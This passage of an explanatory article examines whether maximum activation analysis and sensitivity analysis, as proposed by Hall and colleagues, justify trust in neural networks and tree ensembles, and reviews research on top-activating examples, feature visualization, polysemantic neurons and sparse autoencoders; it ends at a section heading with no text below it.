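# Maximum activation analysis and sensitivity analysis as checks on neural networks and tree ensembles

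## The two checks and the argument from them to trust

Maximum activation analysis and sensitivity analysis are two ways of examining a machine learning model. Such a model learns from past data to turn an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as the probability that the applicant will default. In maximum activation analysis, the analyst finds the inputs that most strongly activate particular parts of the model and compares which parts respond to which inputs. In sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes the inputs slightly, or simulates a scenario such as a recession, and checks whether the outputs stay acceptable.

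*Ideas on interpreting machine learning* (Hall, Ambati and Phan, 2017) presents both techniques as ways of building trust in a model. Hall, Ambati and Phan worked at H2O.ai, a company that sells machine learning software, and they wrote with banks, insurers and other regulated firms in mind, which are legally required to use interpretable models. For decades these firms relied on linear models, which give each variable a fixed coefficient. A given rise in an applicant's savings therefore moves the score by a known amount in a known direction, and a lender can read the reasons for a refusal off the coefficients. Neural networks and tree ensembles often predict better, but their outputs can rise and then fall as a single variable grows, so no single coefficient can describe that variable's effect.

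The usual evidence for such models is error measures on data held back from training. Hall and colleagues accept that this satisfies some specialists, but argue that many practitioners want more, and that further techniques can supply it by letting users observe the "stability and dependability" of a model and its answers. Hall later returned to the subject in *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability* (Hall and Gill, 2019). More recently, *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) also pairs sensitivity analysis with a method for finding the input that a neuron responds to most.

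### Neurons, trees and residuals

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, each done by a unit called a neuron. A neuron takes in several numbers (x), multiplies each by a weight (w), adds up the products and a further number called the bias (b), and passes the total through an activation function (σ). Google's *Neural networks*, a page from an online course, gives the formula as σ(w · x + b). The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights and biases until the network's final output comes close to the known answers.

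Without activation functions, extra layers would add nothing, since a linear step applied to a linear step is still linear. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For example, a neuron in an invented fraud model might receive two inputs, the number of payments a customer made in the last hour (weight 0.5) and the age of the account in years (weight −1), with a bias of 0.5. A customer with six payments and a two-year-old account gives 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the neuron is on and outputs 1.5. A customer with one payment and an eight-year-old account gives 0.5 − 8 + 0.5 = −7, which ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron is off. A real network has far more neurons, and most of them have no such readable meaning.

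A decision tree sorts inputs by testing them against conditions, such as whether an applicant's savings exceed 2,000 dollars. Each input starts at the root, and the result of each test determines which condition comes next, until the input reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, which holds the tree's output. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls the route from root to leaf the inference path. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same output from that tree, even if they differ in other ways.

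A single tree seldom predicts well enough, so practitioners combine many into a tree ensemble. In a random forest, each tree trains on its own random sample of the training examples, which can include the same example more than once, and the forest averages the trees' predictions. The documentation for the software library scikit-learn explains that single trees tend to fit noise in their training data, but averaging trees that differ from one another cancels some of their errors.

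Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, training each one on the error left by the earlier trees. Google's *Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* writes the update as F<sub>i+1</sub> = F<sub>i</sub> − νf<sub>i</sub>, where F<sub>i</sub> is the ensemble so far, f<sub>i</sub> is a new tree trained to predict its error (prediction minus true value), and ν is a small number, often 0.1, that limits how much each tree changes the result. Suppose the true value is 100 and the ensemble starts at 0, so the error is −100. If each new tree predicts the error exactly, the first moves the prediction to 0 − 0.1 × (−100) = 10. The error is then −90, and the second tree moves the prediction to 19. After enough rounds, the prediction comes close to 100.

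XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* points out that random forests and boosted trees are trained differently but are the same kind of model once training is over. In both, the input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the ensemble combines the leaf values. scikit-learn's *Ensembles* recommends boosted trees in particular for tabular data, the format in which banks keep their customer records.

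The residual is the difference between the true value and the prediction. In the boosting example it shrinks from 100 to 90 to 81. Analysts have long plotted residuals to see whether a model fits. The errors of a good model should look random, so a visible pattern points to a fault in the model or the data. Trees don't have activations the way neurons do, so Hall and colleagues also treat a low residual for a tree as the counterpart of a high activation.

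### The argument from activations

Hall and colleagues illustrate maximum activation analysis with two drawings of a neural network, one with a good customer as input and the other with a fraudulent one. Each drawing marks in red the three neurons with the highest activations, and these neurons differ between the two customers. Hall and colleagues take this to indicate that the model's internal structure treats the two classes of input differently. They add that if the pattern held for many customers of both kinds, it would also indicate that the model's internal mechanisms are "stable and dependable". They call the illustration "idealized". It shows what an analyst would hope to find and includes no measurements from a working fraud model.

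From this they draw a general rule. Trust grows when a model handles obviously similar records with similar internal mechanisms and obviously different records with different ones, and it grows further when the contrast repeats over many examples. As an argument, it runs:

1. Obviously similar records activate the same neurons or trees, and obviously different records activate different ones.
2. The pattern repeats across many records.
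3. A model with a repeated pattern of this kind gives dependable answers. *(This step needs evidence.)*
4. So users have good reason to trust the model's answers.

An analyst can run records through the model to check that the pattern exists and repeats, but this doesn't show that the model's answers are right. Hall and colleagues speak of dependable *mechanisms*, and a mechanism can work the same way every time while producing the wrong result. For example, if the fraud model gives high fraud scores to honest customers who travel a lot, those customers may well activate the same neurons as real fraudsters, trip after trip. The drawing would still clearly show one set of red neurons for the customers the model passes and another for those it flags.

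The two groups are also bound to differ in some way. A network computes its output from the activations in its last layer, so two records with different scores must differ in at least one of those activations, whether the scores are right or wrong. The top three neurons could still be the same in both groups, so the drawing contains some information beyond the scores, but much less than it first seems to.

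The rule also relies on the word "obviously" without giving a way to decide which similarities should count. Two loan applicants may match on age, income, job and savings while one of them defaulted last month. They look alike to an analyst skimming the table, but a good model should separate them sharply. An analyst who already knew which similarities mattered for every record would have little need for the model. Comparing neurons also requires an assumption. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* openly adopts the heuristic that each neuron is responsible for extracting a certain feature of the input. Where that assumption fails, a list of highly activated neurons may be little help in explaining how the model reached its answer.

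*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) sets a demanding standard for this kind of argument. It defines intrinsic trust as trust that comes from a model's reasoning process. The user must understand the true process, and that process must match what the user already regards as sound reasoning. The paper's example is a doctor who supports a claim by citing respectable studies. Knowing which three neurons were most active falls well short of this standard, because it locates part of the process without explaining the reasoning.

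### The argument from stable outputs

Hall and colleagues rate sensitivity analysis even more highly, as "perhaps the most important validation technique for machine learning models" beyond the traditional assessments, because a minor change in an input can produce a drastically different prediction. Under the savings condition above, applicants with 2,001 dollars and 1,999 dollars go down different branches, and if many trees in the ensemble split near that figure, their scores may be far apart. Analysts who validate linear models have traditionally worried about unstable coefficients, but Hall and colleagues advise those who move to machine learning to worry more about unstable predictions.

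Sensitivity analysis, as they describe it, covers two different exercises. In one, the analyst corrupts the data lightly and checks that the outputs barely change. In the other, the analyst simulates an important situation, such as an economic shock, and checks whether the outputs change as an expert would expect. A loan default model whose predictions stayed the same in a simulated recession would be stable but useless. Sensitivity analysis can also overlap with maximum activation analysis, since an analyst may perturb the inputs and then see whether the same neurons or trees still respond.

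For lightly corrupted data, which is the case closest to the argument from activations, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The analyst makes small changes to a set of records, and the model's outputs stay almost the same.
2. A model that passes this test will give dependable answers in use. *(This step needs evidence.)*
3. So users have good reason to trust the model's answers.

The marked step involves two inferences. The first is from the changes the analyst tried to all the changes that will occur in use, although even a small table allows more combinations of small changes than anyone could run. The second is from stable answers to correct ones. A fraud model that gave every customer the same low score would pass any stability test but never catch a fraudster. If one customer in a hundred were a fraudster, it would also be right 99 percent of the time.

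Jacovi and Miller's account fits this argument better. They use "extrinsic trust" for trust that comes from a model's behaviour under evaluation, as when patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. They argue that this amounts to trusting the evaluation scheme. The test data must represent the cases the model will face, those cases must not change much over time, and a good result on the chosen measure must imply that the model can do what the user relies on it to do. Sensitivity analysis can meet all three conditions if the user relies on the model to be stable, but it fails the third if the user relies on the model to catch fraud.

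### Four meanings of "dependable"

Both arguments conclude that a model can be trusted, which always means trusted to do something in particular. Jacovi and Miller say that users trust a model to keep a "contract", meaning the specific behaviour they expect, and that any discussion of trust should state the contract explicitly. One credit-scoring model can involve several contracts, because the loan officer who uses it fears lending to someone who will default, while the applicant fears a refusal or a higher interest rate that the facts do not justify.

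Hall and colleagues never specify the contract, and they use "dependable" in several senses. They apply the word to a model whose residuals look random, which concerns how well it fits the true values, and to internal mechanisms that respond in a repeated pattern. Elsewhere they want a model to change in "dependable, predictable ways over time". These are separate properties, and it helps to distinguish four such properties.

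| Meaning | What must hold | Example from a fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent on tested inputs | Among the records tried, those of the same kind produce the same kind of response, in the model's internal parts or in its output | All the tested cases of card theft activate the same neurons |
| Stable near them | Small changes to a tested record leave the output nearly unchanged | Adding a few cents to a payment does not turn a pass into a flag |
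| Correct | The output matches the truth, for records like those in the test data | The customers with high scores really are committing fraud |
| Reliable under new conditions | The output stays correct when the data differ from those used to build and test the model | The scores still pick out fraud after criminals change their methods |

A model with output f(x) for a record x is stable at x when |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every perturbation δ up to a stated size. The analyst chooses both that size and the tolerance ε. The formula doesn't include the true answer, so a model can be stable at a record that it gets wrong. A model may also classify every tested record correctly and still change its answer on some of them when a payment moves by one cent.

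*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures these properties separately and builds the same independence into its scores. It covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as modifying code or managing a database. The researchers score consistency by running each task several times and computing (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They score robustness by dividing the agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its ordinary accuracy and capping the result at 1, so an agent that completes one task in five under both conditions scores 1. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their consistency score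 compares repeated runs of one task. A typical fraud model returns the same score whenever it receives the same record, so for the models here the informative comparison is between different records of the same kind.

A model's correctness today is weak evidence that it will be correct under new conditions. Jacovi and Miller mention a medical classifier that does well on samples like its training data and poorly on samples with features that were rare there. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also separates current accuracy from performance under new conditions. It has banks compare a model's outputs with real-world outcomes and, as a separate component, keep monitoring its performance as clients, products and markets change.

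Whether a good result from either check supports more than consistency or stability is an empirical question, and Jacovi and Miller suggest a way to approach it. They count trust as warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and they propose testing this by measuring users' trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. Trust that comes from a polished interface fails the test because it would stay the same if the model got worse. An analyst can test the two checks the same way, by damaging the fraud model so that it misses more fraud and then seeing whether its activation patterns look less orderly or its outputs less stable.

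## Finding the inputs that activate a neuron most

The drawings by Hall and colleagues mark the neurons that a given customer activates most, but they do not show what those neurons respond to. To find out, an analyst has to choose one neuron and look for the inputs that activate it most, either by searching a dataset or by constructing an input through optimization. Researchers have developed and tested both methods mainly on networks that classify images or process text, so the evidence applies to bank records only by analogy.

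### Searching a dataset

The analyst runs every input in the dataset through the network, records the neuron's activation for each, and sorts the inputs from highest to lowest activation. The analyst then looks for something shared by the top ten or twenty, called the neuron's top-activating examples. For the neuron in the invented fraud model, these examples would be new accounts with many payments in a short time, and the analyst might label the neuron accordingly.

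In real networks, a neuron often produces many activations for a single input, so researchers must also decide how to reduce them to one score. An image network applies the same weights at every position in a picture, which produces a grid of activations called a channel. Researchers usually treat the channel as one unit and average over it. In a language model, each neuron has a separate activation at every token (a word or piece of a word). *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) sorts passages by their mean activation, while *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) records the highest activation in each passage. If a neuron responds strongly to one rare word, a passage containing that word can have a high maximum and a low mean, so the two rules can produce different lists.

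### Constructing an input

A dataset holds only what somebody collected, and the input that a neuron responds to most may not be in it. Activation maximization removes this limit by constructing the input. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, trace the technique to Dumitru Erhan and colleagues, who proposed it in 2009. It treats the search as an optimization problem:

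x* = arg max<sub>x</sub> f(x)

Here f(x) is the chosen neuron's activation for the input x, and the network's weights stay fixed. For an image, the analyst usually starts from random noise and computes the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly. The analyst then moves the whole input a small step in that direction and repeats:

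x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

The number η sets the step size. Training a network uses the same calculus but changes the weights instead of the inputs. Zhu and Cangelosi take 1,000 steps for each picture. The procedure finds a nearby local maximum, which may not be the highest one.

The fraud neuron shows how the climb can lead to impossible inputs. Wherever the neuron is on, its gradient is its two weights, 0.5 for payments and −1 for account age. The climb can start from the earlier customer with six payments, a two-year-old account and an activation of 1.5. With η = 1, the first step leads to 6.5 payments and a one-year-old account, with an activation of 2.75. The second leads to seven payments and an account age of zero, with an activation of 4. The third leads to 7.5 payments and an account age of −1 year, with an activation of 5.25. No such customer can exist, but the formula doesn't restrict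 the inputs to possible values.

With images, the plain update rule tends to produce fine, noisy texture that strongly activates the neuron but that people can't interpret. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that networks are sensitive to small, rapidly varying patterns, whereas natural images consist mostly of smooth variation. Researchers therefore add regularization, meaning penalties or constraints that keep the result close to a natural input. In 2017, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert combined several kinds and produced pictures with recognizable objects and textures. They penalized large differences between neighbouring pixels, shifted and distorted the image during optimization to keep only patterns that withstood these changes, and adjusted the image's spatial frequencies instead of its individual pixels. Researchers call the results feature visualizations.

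Supporters of the technique say its main advantage is that it separates what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. Dog eyes usually appear on dog faces, so the photographs that activate a neuron most may not show which of the two it responds to. An optimized picture should contain only what raises the activation. Regularization weakens this argument because the picture then also reflects the analyst's idea of what a natural image looks like.

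### Automatic descriptions of language models

Work on language models relies mostly on top-activating examples, because gradient steps require inputs that can change by small amounts, as pixels can but words can't. These models have far too many neurons for people to read all the examples, so researchers now use another language model to read them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which Steven Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers pass a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate a neuron most, and give them to a larger language model together with the activation at each token. The larger model writes a short description of what the passages share. To score the description, a language model uses it to predict the neuron's activations on text, and the researchers compute the correlation between the predicted and real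 activations.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property that researchers call polysemanticity. One common explanation is that the network has more features to represent than it has neurons, and so spreads each feature over several neurons. Researchers therefore often describe the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a second, smaller-scale network that learns to rewrite the activations of one layer as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. If a is the vector of the layer's activations, the autoencoder computes features z and then a reconstruction â:

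z = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>a + b<sub>enc</sub>),  â = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b<sub>dec</sub>

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the training objective as the average of ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to a single concept. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, report that typical sparse autoencoders learn between 16,384 and 262,144 features, of which usually less than 1 percent are active on any one input. They describe a feature that activates on spelling mistakes such as "freind", "adress" and "recieve". To name such a feature, researchers list the inputs that activate it most, as they do for a neuron.

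### When the dataset changes the meaning

A theme shared by the examples that most activate a neuron may come from the dataset as much as from the neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this problem in the final layer of the language model BERT. Any one of three datasets would have supported a confident label for neuron 221, but the sentences that most activated it had a different theme in each. They asked about the meaning of songs in questions from the website Quora, described dated historical events in Wikipedia, and showed characters taking objects out of a pocket or briefcase in novels.

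Bolukbasi and colleagues drew sentences from four datasets and had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten. Both annotators found one in 80 percent of the sets that activated a neuron most, compared with 14 percent of the sets drawn at random. But they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. The researchers also ranked sentences along random directions, which combine all the neurons' activations using random weights, and both annotators found patterns in 82 percent of those sets. The samples were small, at 25 neurons and 33 random directions, but if an arbitrary mixture of neurons produces themes as often as a single neuron does, a clear theme in a neuron's top examples is little reason to think that the neuron represents that theme.

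Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences that score highest along almost any direction resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the highest-scoring Quora questions lie in a different place from the highest-scoring sentences from the novels. Annotators also contributed, as some found patterns nearly three times as often as others.

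Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some meanings that held across datasets. In any one dataset, 23 to 30 percent of the neuron-word pairs they examined showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. This held in all four datasets for only 1.9 percent of the pairs, though that is far more than chance would produce. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. A bank, for example, would check whether a "stolen card" neuron found in one year's card payments still has the same kind of top examples in bank transfers or in another country.

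*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) defends the method for next-token neurons, which promote one particular word as the model's next output. It argues that these neurons should behave more consistently than neurons in general. Its examples also come from The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of top examples drew on at least two of them. This defence is reasonable for next-token neurons, though the paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activation only in one kind of text.

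### What synthetic images reveal about the network

Constructed inputs avoid the choice of dataset, but they introduce another problem because they are unlike anything the network was trained on. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether an image network processes such pictures the way it processes photographs. They used the image classifier Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet, and chose neurons in its last layer because it is certain what each one represents, such as crocodiles or airplanes. If the picture optimized to activate the crocodile neuron explains how the network recognizes crocodiles, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as crocodile photographs do.

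For each layer, the researchers computed the rank correlation between the activations produced by optimized images and by photographs. They scaled the result so that 1 was the similarity between photographs of the same class, such as two crocodiles, and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a crocodile and an airplane. The score stayed close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, crocodile photographs had no more in common with the optimized crocodile than with photographs of flowers, dogs or pizza.

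Part of the gap may be due to the odd colours and textures of synthetic pictures, to which early layers are especially sensitive. But a synthetic picture that activates the crocodile neuron through a different path in the network can't show how a photograph activates it. The experiment covered one network and its last layer, and it would be useful to know how far newer visualization methods close the gap.

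Geirhos and colleagues also looked for silent units, which stay at zero for every training image in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In three versions of the image classifier ResNet, 2.28 to 4.36 percent of units were silent, while Inception-V1 had only 11 silent units. Under 1 percent of whole channels were silent, but their visualizations looked just as rich as those of active channels. An analyst who saw only the visualizations would therefore attribute a function to some channels that never activate on the training photographs.

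A neuron's role also depends on what later layers do with its output. Geirhos and colleagues cite a neuroscience study in which Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski examined a network whose units looked like edge detectors. The units' outgoing connections showed that the network used them to tell convex surfaces from concave ones. Similarly, a neuron in a fraud model might respond to bursts of payments while the next layer uses it to *lower* the fraud score, perhaps because it mostly picks out people paying for a holiday. Neither top-activating examples nor an optimized input would reveal this. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can change its visualizations almost at will while barely changing its accuracy.

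Their theorem limits what anyone can learn about a function from its extremes, however good the pictures are. Suppose an analyst knows the inputs at which a neuron's activation is lowest and highest, and its values there, f<sub>min</sub> and f<sub>max</sub>, and wants a rule for predicting the activation at any other input. Always guessing the midpoint is a crude rule, but it is never wrong by more than (f<sub>max</sub> − f<sub>min</sub>)/2. They prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For every rule and every function f in the class, the class contains another function f′ that has the same extremes and for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some input.

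Suppose the activations of two neurons both rise from 0 to 1 as a payment grows from nothing to 10,000 dollars. One jumps to nearly 1 at 50 dollars, and the other stays near 0 until 9,900. They have the same extremes, but at 5,000 dollars one is near 1 and the other is near 0. Knowing that the activation only ever rises therefore doesn't help. The theorem covers such functions as well as piecewise linear ones, the kind that ReLU networks compute. For convex functions, the guaranteed error falls from a half to a quarter of the range. If the analyst knows that the activation changes slowly enough, they can at least use the extremes to tell whether a given input's activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

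An analyst can reliably predict a neuron's other responses from its maximum only if the neuron computes a constant function or a straight line in a single variable. If the fraud neuron were linear in the number of payments and the age of the account, its maximum would be at many payments and a new account. This shows the sign of each weight but not their relative sizes, so the analyst couldn't tell how the neuron responds to many payments on an old account.

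The theorem concerns guarantees, and a method without a guarantee may still work well on the networks people train. Geirhos and colleagues say that feature visualization is not a "dead end", and suggest designing networks whose structure makes the pictures more reliable. They report some early support for this idea. People found units easier to interpret when the first steps of the climb followed a straighter path, although the correlation was modest (−0.36 between the angle of the path and the interpretability score).

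### Whether people can predict a neuron's activation

To learn whether such pictures help find faults, researchers have to plant a fault and look for it. They can more easily test whether people understand a single neuron, by asking them to predict what it will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as the share of correct predictions people make with it, minus the share they make without it. The subtraction matters because people can sometimes guess well from the question alone.

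Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran a test of this kind on Inception-V1. Participants saw reference images for a channel, then had to pick which of two new photographs activated it more strongly. They were right 92 percent of the time with top-activating photographs as references and 82 percent with optimized pictures. Without references, they did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Both methods therefore helped participants predict what activates a channel, and the simpler one, showing photographs, helped more. When participants saw only a single reference image, accuracy fell to 73 percent for photographs and 65 percent for optimized pictures. Participants who saw photographs were also faster and more confident, and experts did no better than lay people.

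In this test, people recognize a resemblance between images. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a harder one to check the claim that optimized pictures isolate causes. They made two versions of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square patch covering a different place, and asked participants which version activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to the eyes rather than the whole dog should be able to answer. Participants scored 68 percent with optimized pictures, 66 to 67 percent with top-activating photographs and other kinds of reference image, and 60 percent with no references. The optimized pictures therefore didn't show the supposed advantage in causal understanding.

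Both experiments took their photographs from the very top of a unit's range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) also tested less extreme photographs. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image models, starting with an easy version of the task that used the most and least activating photographs in the dataset. With photographs as references, people scored around 80 percent for all nine models. Accuracy was no higher for larger models or for models trained on more data. They then repeated the experiment on two models with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were optimized pictures.

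The distribution of activations was a single smooth hump, with no separate group of images at the top. This suggests that people had learned to recognize a unit's extremes but understood little of its ordinary behaviour. The less extreme photographs could still have activated the units for a different reason, which would make the task unfair. The limited understanding of ordinary behaviour is a serious problem when checking a fraud model, because most customers will fall well short of a neuron's highest activations, but their scores still depend on that neuron.

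Later methods have produced much clearer pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects real images that are relevant to the neuron and optimizes a new image until its activations in several layers follow a similar distribution, instead of maximizing the neuron's activation. This discourages repeated eyes or stripes, which real photographs seldom contain. The method also weights each feature from an earlier layer by its relevance to the neuron, so the grass behind an animal is less likely to appear in the picture.

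Görgün and colleagues tested whether CLIP, a separate image model, could name the class that each picture showed. For pictures made from a ResNet, CLIP was right for 67 percent of VITAL's and 13 percent of those from MACO, an earlier leading method. The 58 participants in a separate study also rated VITAL's pictures as better matches for given words and photographs. VITAL addresses the complaint that visualizations are unreadable, and matching the earlier layers may also reduce the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues measured. However, it needs a set of reference images, which gives up some of the independence from data that made activation maximization attractive.

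### Neurons with several meanings

An accurate description of the input that activates a neuron most can still be a poor summary of the neuron if it responds to other things as well. To find such cases, Kopf and colleagues took 1,000 passages from the top 1 percent of a neuron's activations, sorted them into five clusters by meaning, and had a language model describe each cluster separately. One neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL had earlier been labelled "possibly monosemantic", meaning it seemed to respond to a single concept. The new procedure produced separate descriptions of this neuron, covering quantities, personal experiences and the use of words like "a" and "an".

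A language model can produce a plausible description of almost anything, so Kopf and colleagues tested the descriptions by generating new text to match them and measuring how often it activated the neuron more than unrelated text did. For the best of a neuron's five descriptions, the figure was 85 percent, but it was still 65 percent when they shuffled the descriptions among neurons, because one of the five will often fit by chance. The average over all five is the safer guide, and it was 65 percent for the real descriptions and 52 percent for the shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore carry information, but a typical one predicts the neuron's activation only weakly.

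Estimates of how many meanings a neuron has vary with the model and the counting method. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found averages of about 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller language models. They broke an initial description into single conditions, grouped the conditions, and repeatedly revised each description against the neuron's real activations. The revisions raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) studied an image network and found that most of the neurons whose top image patches split into groups had two or three groups.

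These counts rely on high activations. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, also studied lower activations and found that different concepts tend to fall in different ranges. They ran labelled texts through several language models and plotted each neuron's activations separately for each label. Each label's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped curve, and in the neurons most relevant to a concept, the curves for different labels overlapped only a little. One neuron in a Llama model mainly tracked business news. Texts near the middle of its business range were about company earnings and share prices, while those near the upper end shifted towards technology and those near the lower end towards world news. An analyst who read only the texts with the highest activations might well have called it a technology neuron.

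This suggests assigning a concept to a range of a neuron's activations rather than to the whole neuron. Haider and colleagues use the interval from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations for that concept and τ sets the width. They tested this by trying to erase one concept from a model without disturbing the others. Intervening only when an activation fell inside the concept's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than switching off entire neurons. The ranges overlap much more in less relevant neurons and in early layers, so they don't separate concepts clearly in every neuron.

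The same experiments partly support looking at high activations. Haider and colleagues compared three ways of ranking neurons to choose which to switch off, and ranking by activation suppressed the target concept most. High activation can therefore be a good guide to where a concept matters in a network, even if it does not reliably show everything a neuron does.

Sparse autoencoders address the problem by replacing neurons with features that should each have one meaning. These features are generally easier to interpret, but they never reconstruct the model's activations perfectly, so they miss part of what the model computes. Kim and colleagues also describe pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily, such as two that each respond to a random share of mathematical terms. Each feature looks sensible when an analyst reads its top examples alone, and the analyst can find the problem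 only by comparing the two lists. Other features respond to inputs with no common theme.

Descriptions can also fail when the feature is sound, because the language model that reads the examples may miss a shared word ending or tone. There are no known correct descriptions to check against, and in the standard procedure one language model grades descriptions written by another. Kim and colleagues therefore compare three independently written descriptions and three different scores for each feature, and send the doubtful cases to human experts.

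Golimblevskaia and colleagues try to depend less on examples. For features that respond to particular words regardless of context, they use the network's weights to find candidate words, then check that each word activates the feature. For features that depend on context, they sample activations from the whole range instead of only the top, and trace which earlier words and features caused each one. They then group the examples by these causes, which can separate two meanings that look alike in the text.

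Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, avoid the autoencoder's reconstruction error by splitting the neuron itself. They collect the image regions that activate it most and calculate how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to each activation. A neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans usually receives its input from different neurons for each, so the contributions fall into three clusters. They then replace the neuron with three subunits and divide its incoming weights among them so that their outputs always add up to the original one. This leaves the network's predictions unchanged and lets an analyst inspect the dog subunit separately. However, the clusters still come from top-activating examples, so if the dataset contains no violins, the method cannot reveal that the neuron responds to them.

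## Comparing the neurons that respond to similar and dissimilar inputs

Maximum activation analysis involves describing what a single neuron responds to, then comparing the neurons that respond to different customers. Hall and colleagues base their conclusion about trust on this comparison, which readers have to make by eye from the drawings. To quantify the comparison, an analyst has to choose a layer, a way to score the overlap between two records, and the pairs of records to compare.

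### Measuring the overlap

Researchers usually choose a layer near the output, because later layers tend to respond to more abstract properties of the input. The analyst runs each record through the network and notes the layer's activations. Writing 1 for every positive activation and 0 for every other one gives the record's activation pattern. Suppose that one layer of the invented fraud model has six neurons, and that three customers produce these activations:

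| Customer | Activations of neurons 1 to 6 | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| First good customer | 2.0, 1.5, 0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 110100 |
| Second good customer | 1.8, 0.4, 0, 1.1, 0.6, 0 | 110110 |
| Fraudster | 0, 0, 1.2, 0, 0.7, 2.1 | 001011 |

Several measures can score the overlap. The Hamming distance counts the neurons that are on for one customer and off for the other. Another measure counts the neurons in both customers' top three, which is the comparison in the drawings by Hall and colleagues. Rank correlation compares the order of all six activations and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

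| Pair | Hamming distance | Shared top-three neurons | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two good customers | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| First good customer and fraudster | 6 | 0 | −0.87 |
| Second good customer and fraudster | 5 | 1 | −0.80 |

All three measures place the two good customers closest together, but each discards some information. The Hamming distance ignores the size of an activation, so a neuron that rises from 0.1 to 10 counts as unchanged. The top-three count leaves out every neuron ranked below third. Both good customers activate neuron 2, for example, but it is in the top three only for the first. Rank correlation uses every neuron but ignores how far apart the activations are, and the many zeros in a ReLU layer produce ties that can make two records look alike.

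*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) explains that a ReLU network is linear within each activation region, which is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern across all the neurons. The paper uses this fact to connect patterns with ranges of activations. If two customers' records activate the same neurons in every layer, the network applies the same linear formula to both, so in this precise sense it handles them with the same mechanism. The formula can still be wrong for one or both of them, and a match in a single layer is weaker than a match in all of them.

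Three customers are too few to establish a pattern, so the analyst repeats the comparison over many pairs and averages the overlap within each group and between groups. With 100 good customers and 100 fraudsters, there are 4,950 pairs within each group and 10,000 between them. Under Hall and colleagues' rule, the average overlap should be higher within groups than between them.

The analyst should group the inputs by something other than the model's own scores, or the comparison becomes circular. For a fraud model, the analyst can use confirmed cases. Elsewhere in their article, Hall and colleagues suggest plotting customer records in two dimensions and checking that known groups, such as older, richer customers and younger, less affluent ones, form compact, separate clusters. The analyst could also compare activations between these groups.

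### Why the comparison needs baselines

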